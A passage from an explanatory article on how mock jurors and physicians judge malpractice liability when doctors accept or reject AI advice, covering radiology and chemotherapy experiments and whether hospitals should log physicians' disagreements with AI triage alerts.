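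Participants received an explanation of a radiologist's duty of care before they read the second case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the results may not predict real verdicts. Each participant also judged a short written scenario alone, while real jurors hear from witnesses and deliberate together.

### Judgments about treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports another set of experiments, in which US adults judged a physician's treatment decision for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made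 that decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. Higher scores mean a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability.

| AI advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
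| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the German physicians' score for accepting the nonstandard dose as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07. All four groups gave the lowest score to a physician who rejected standard advice. Accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice made little difference to the score. Tacconelli and colleagues present the new US results as a replication, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

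### How far the findings apply to an aborted procedure

The missed-bleed experiments are most relevant to an operator who overlooks a clot that the software correctly reported. In both situations, the AI was right, the physician saw no problem and the patient went without needed care. Jurors also judge both with hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them.

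However, an operator with a clear angiogram is in a stronger position than the radiologist in the experiments, who had the same scan as the AI. The angiogram gives the operator a later and more direct view of the artery. If the clot had dissolved, the defense can show jurors an angiogram of the open vessel. The experiments did not test how people judge a physician who rejects an AI result because of better evidence.

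Claims against operators may also involve different issues from claims against radiologists. In a review of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, covered in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. A dispute over an angiogram could involve diagnosis, but also the operator's technique, the patient's consent and how the team handled a complication.

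The chemotherapy experiment tested something closer to the opposite mistake, in which an operator treats an open artery because of an alert. Participants were fairly lenient towards physicians who accepted nonstandard advice that harmed the patient. But that AI was approved to recommend treatment, and the physician had no image showing that it was wrong. An operator who follows triage software despite an angiogram that clearly shows an open artery shouldn't expect the same leniency.

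### Is it safer not to record a disagreement?

Some radiologists at the 2026 European congress feared that a recorded disagreement could count against them, and the mock-juror results make that fear reasonable. If the AI was right, a log entry shows that the physician knew about its finding and rejected it.

Leaving out the entry would give the physician little protection, though, because the software and the hospital's messaging system usually keep a time-stamped copy of the alert that the patient's lawyer may find. The record would then lack the physician's reason for rejecting the alert. A timed note of an independent first reading could also help the defense, judging by the second Brown experiment.

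The log is also useful in court, because a hospital can't tell a jury how often its software is wrong unless it has counted the errors. The log corrects a misleading public record as well. Carey quotes the radiologist Hugh Harvey as saying that published data make radiology AI look "incredibly safe" because so few people publish reports of its errors.

A hospital can reduce the risk to physicians by keeping the facts in the patient's chart and the later review of who or what was at fault in a separate quality file. In the US, a 2005 federal law shields many safety analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organization from use in lawsuits. The law doesn't cover the patient's chart, and state protections vary, so the hospital should get legal advice before it sets up the quality file. Once a patient has complained, nobody should delete or rewrite an entry, because a court may let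 jurors assume the missing record was unfavorable.
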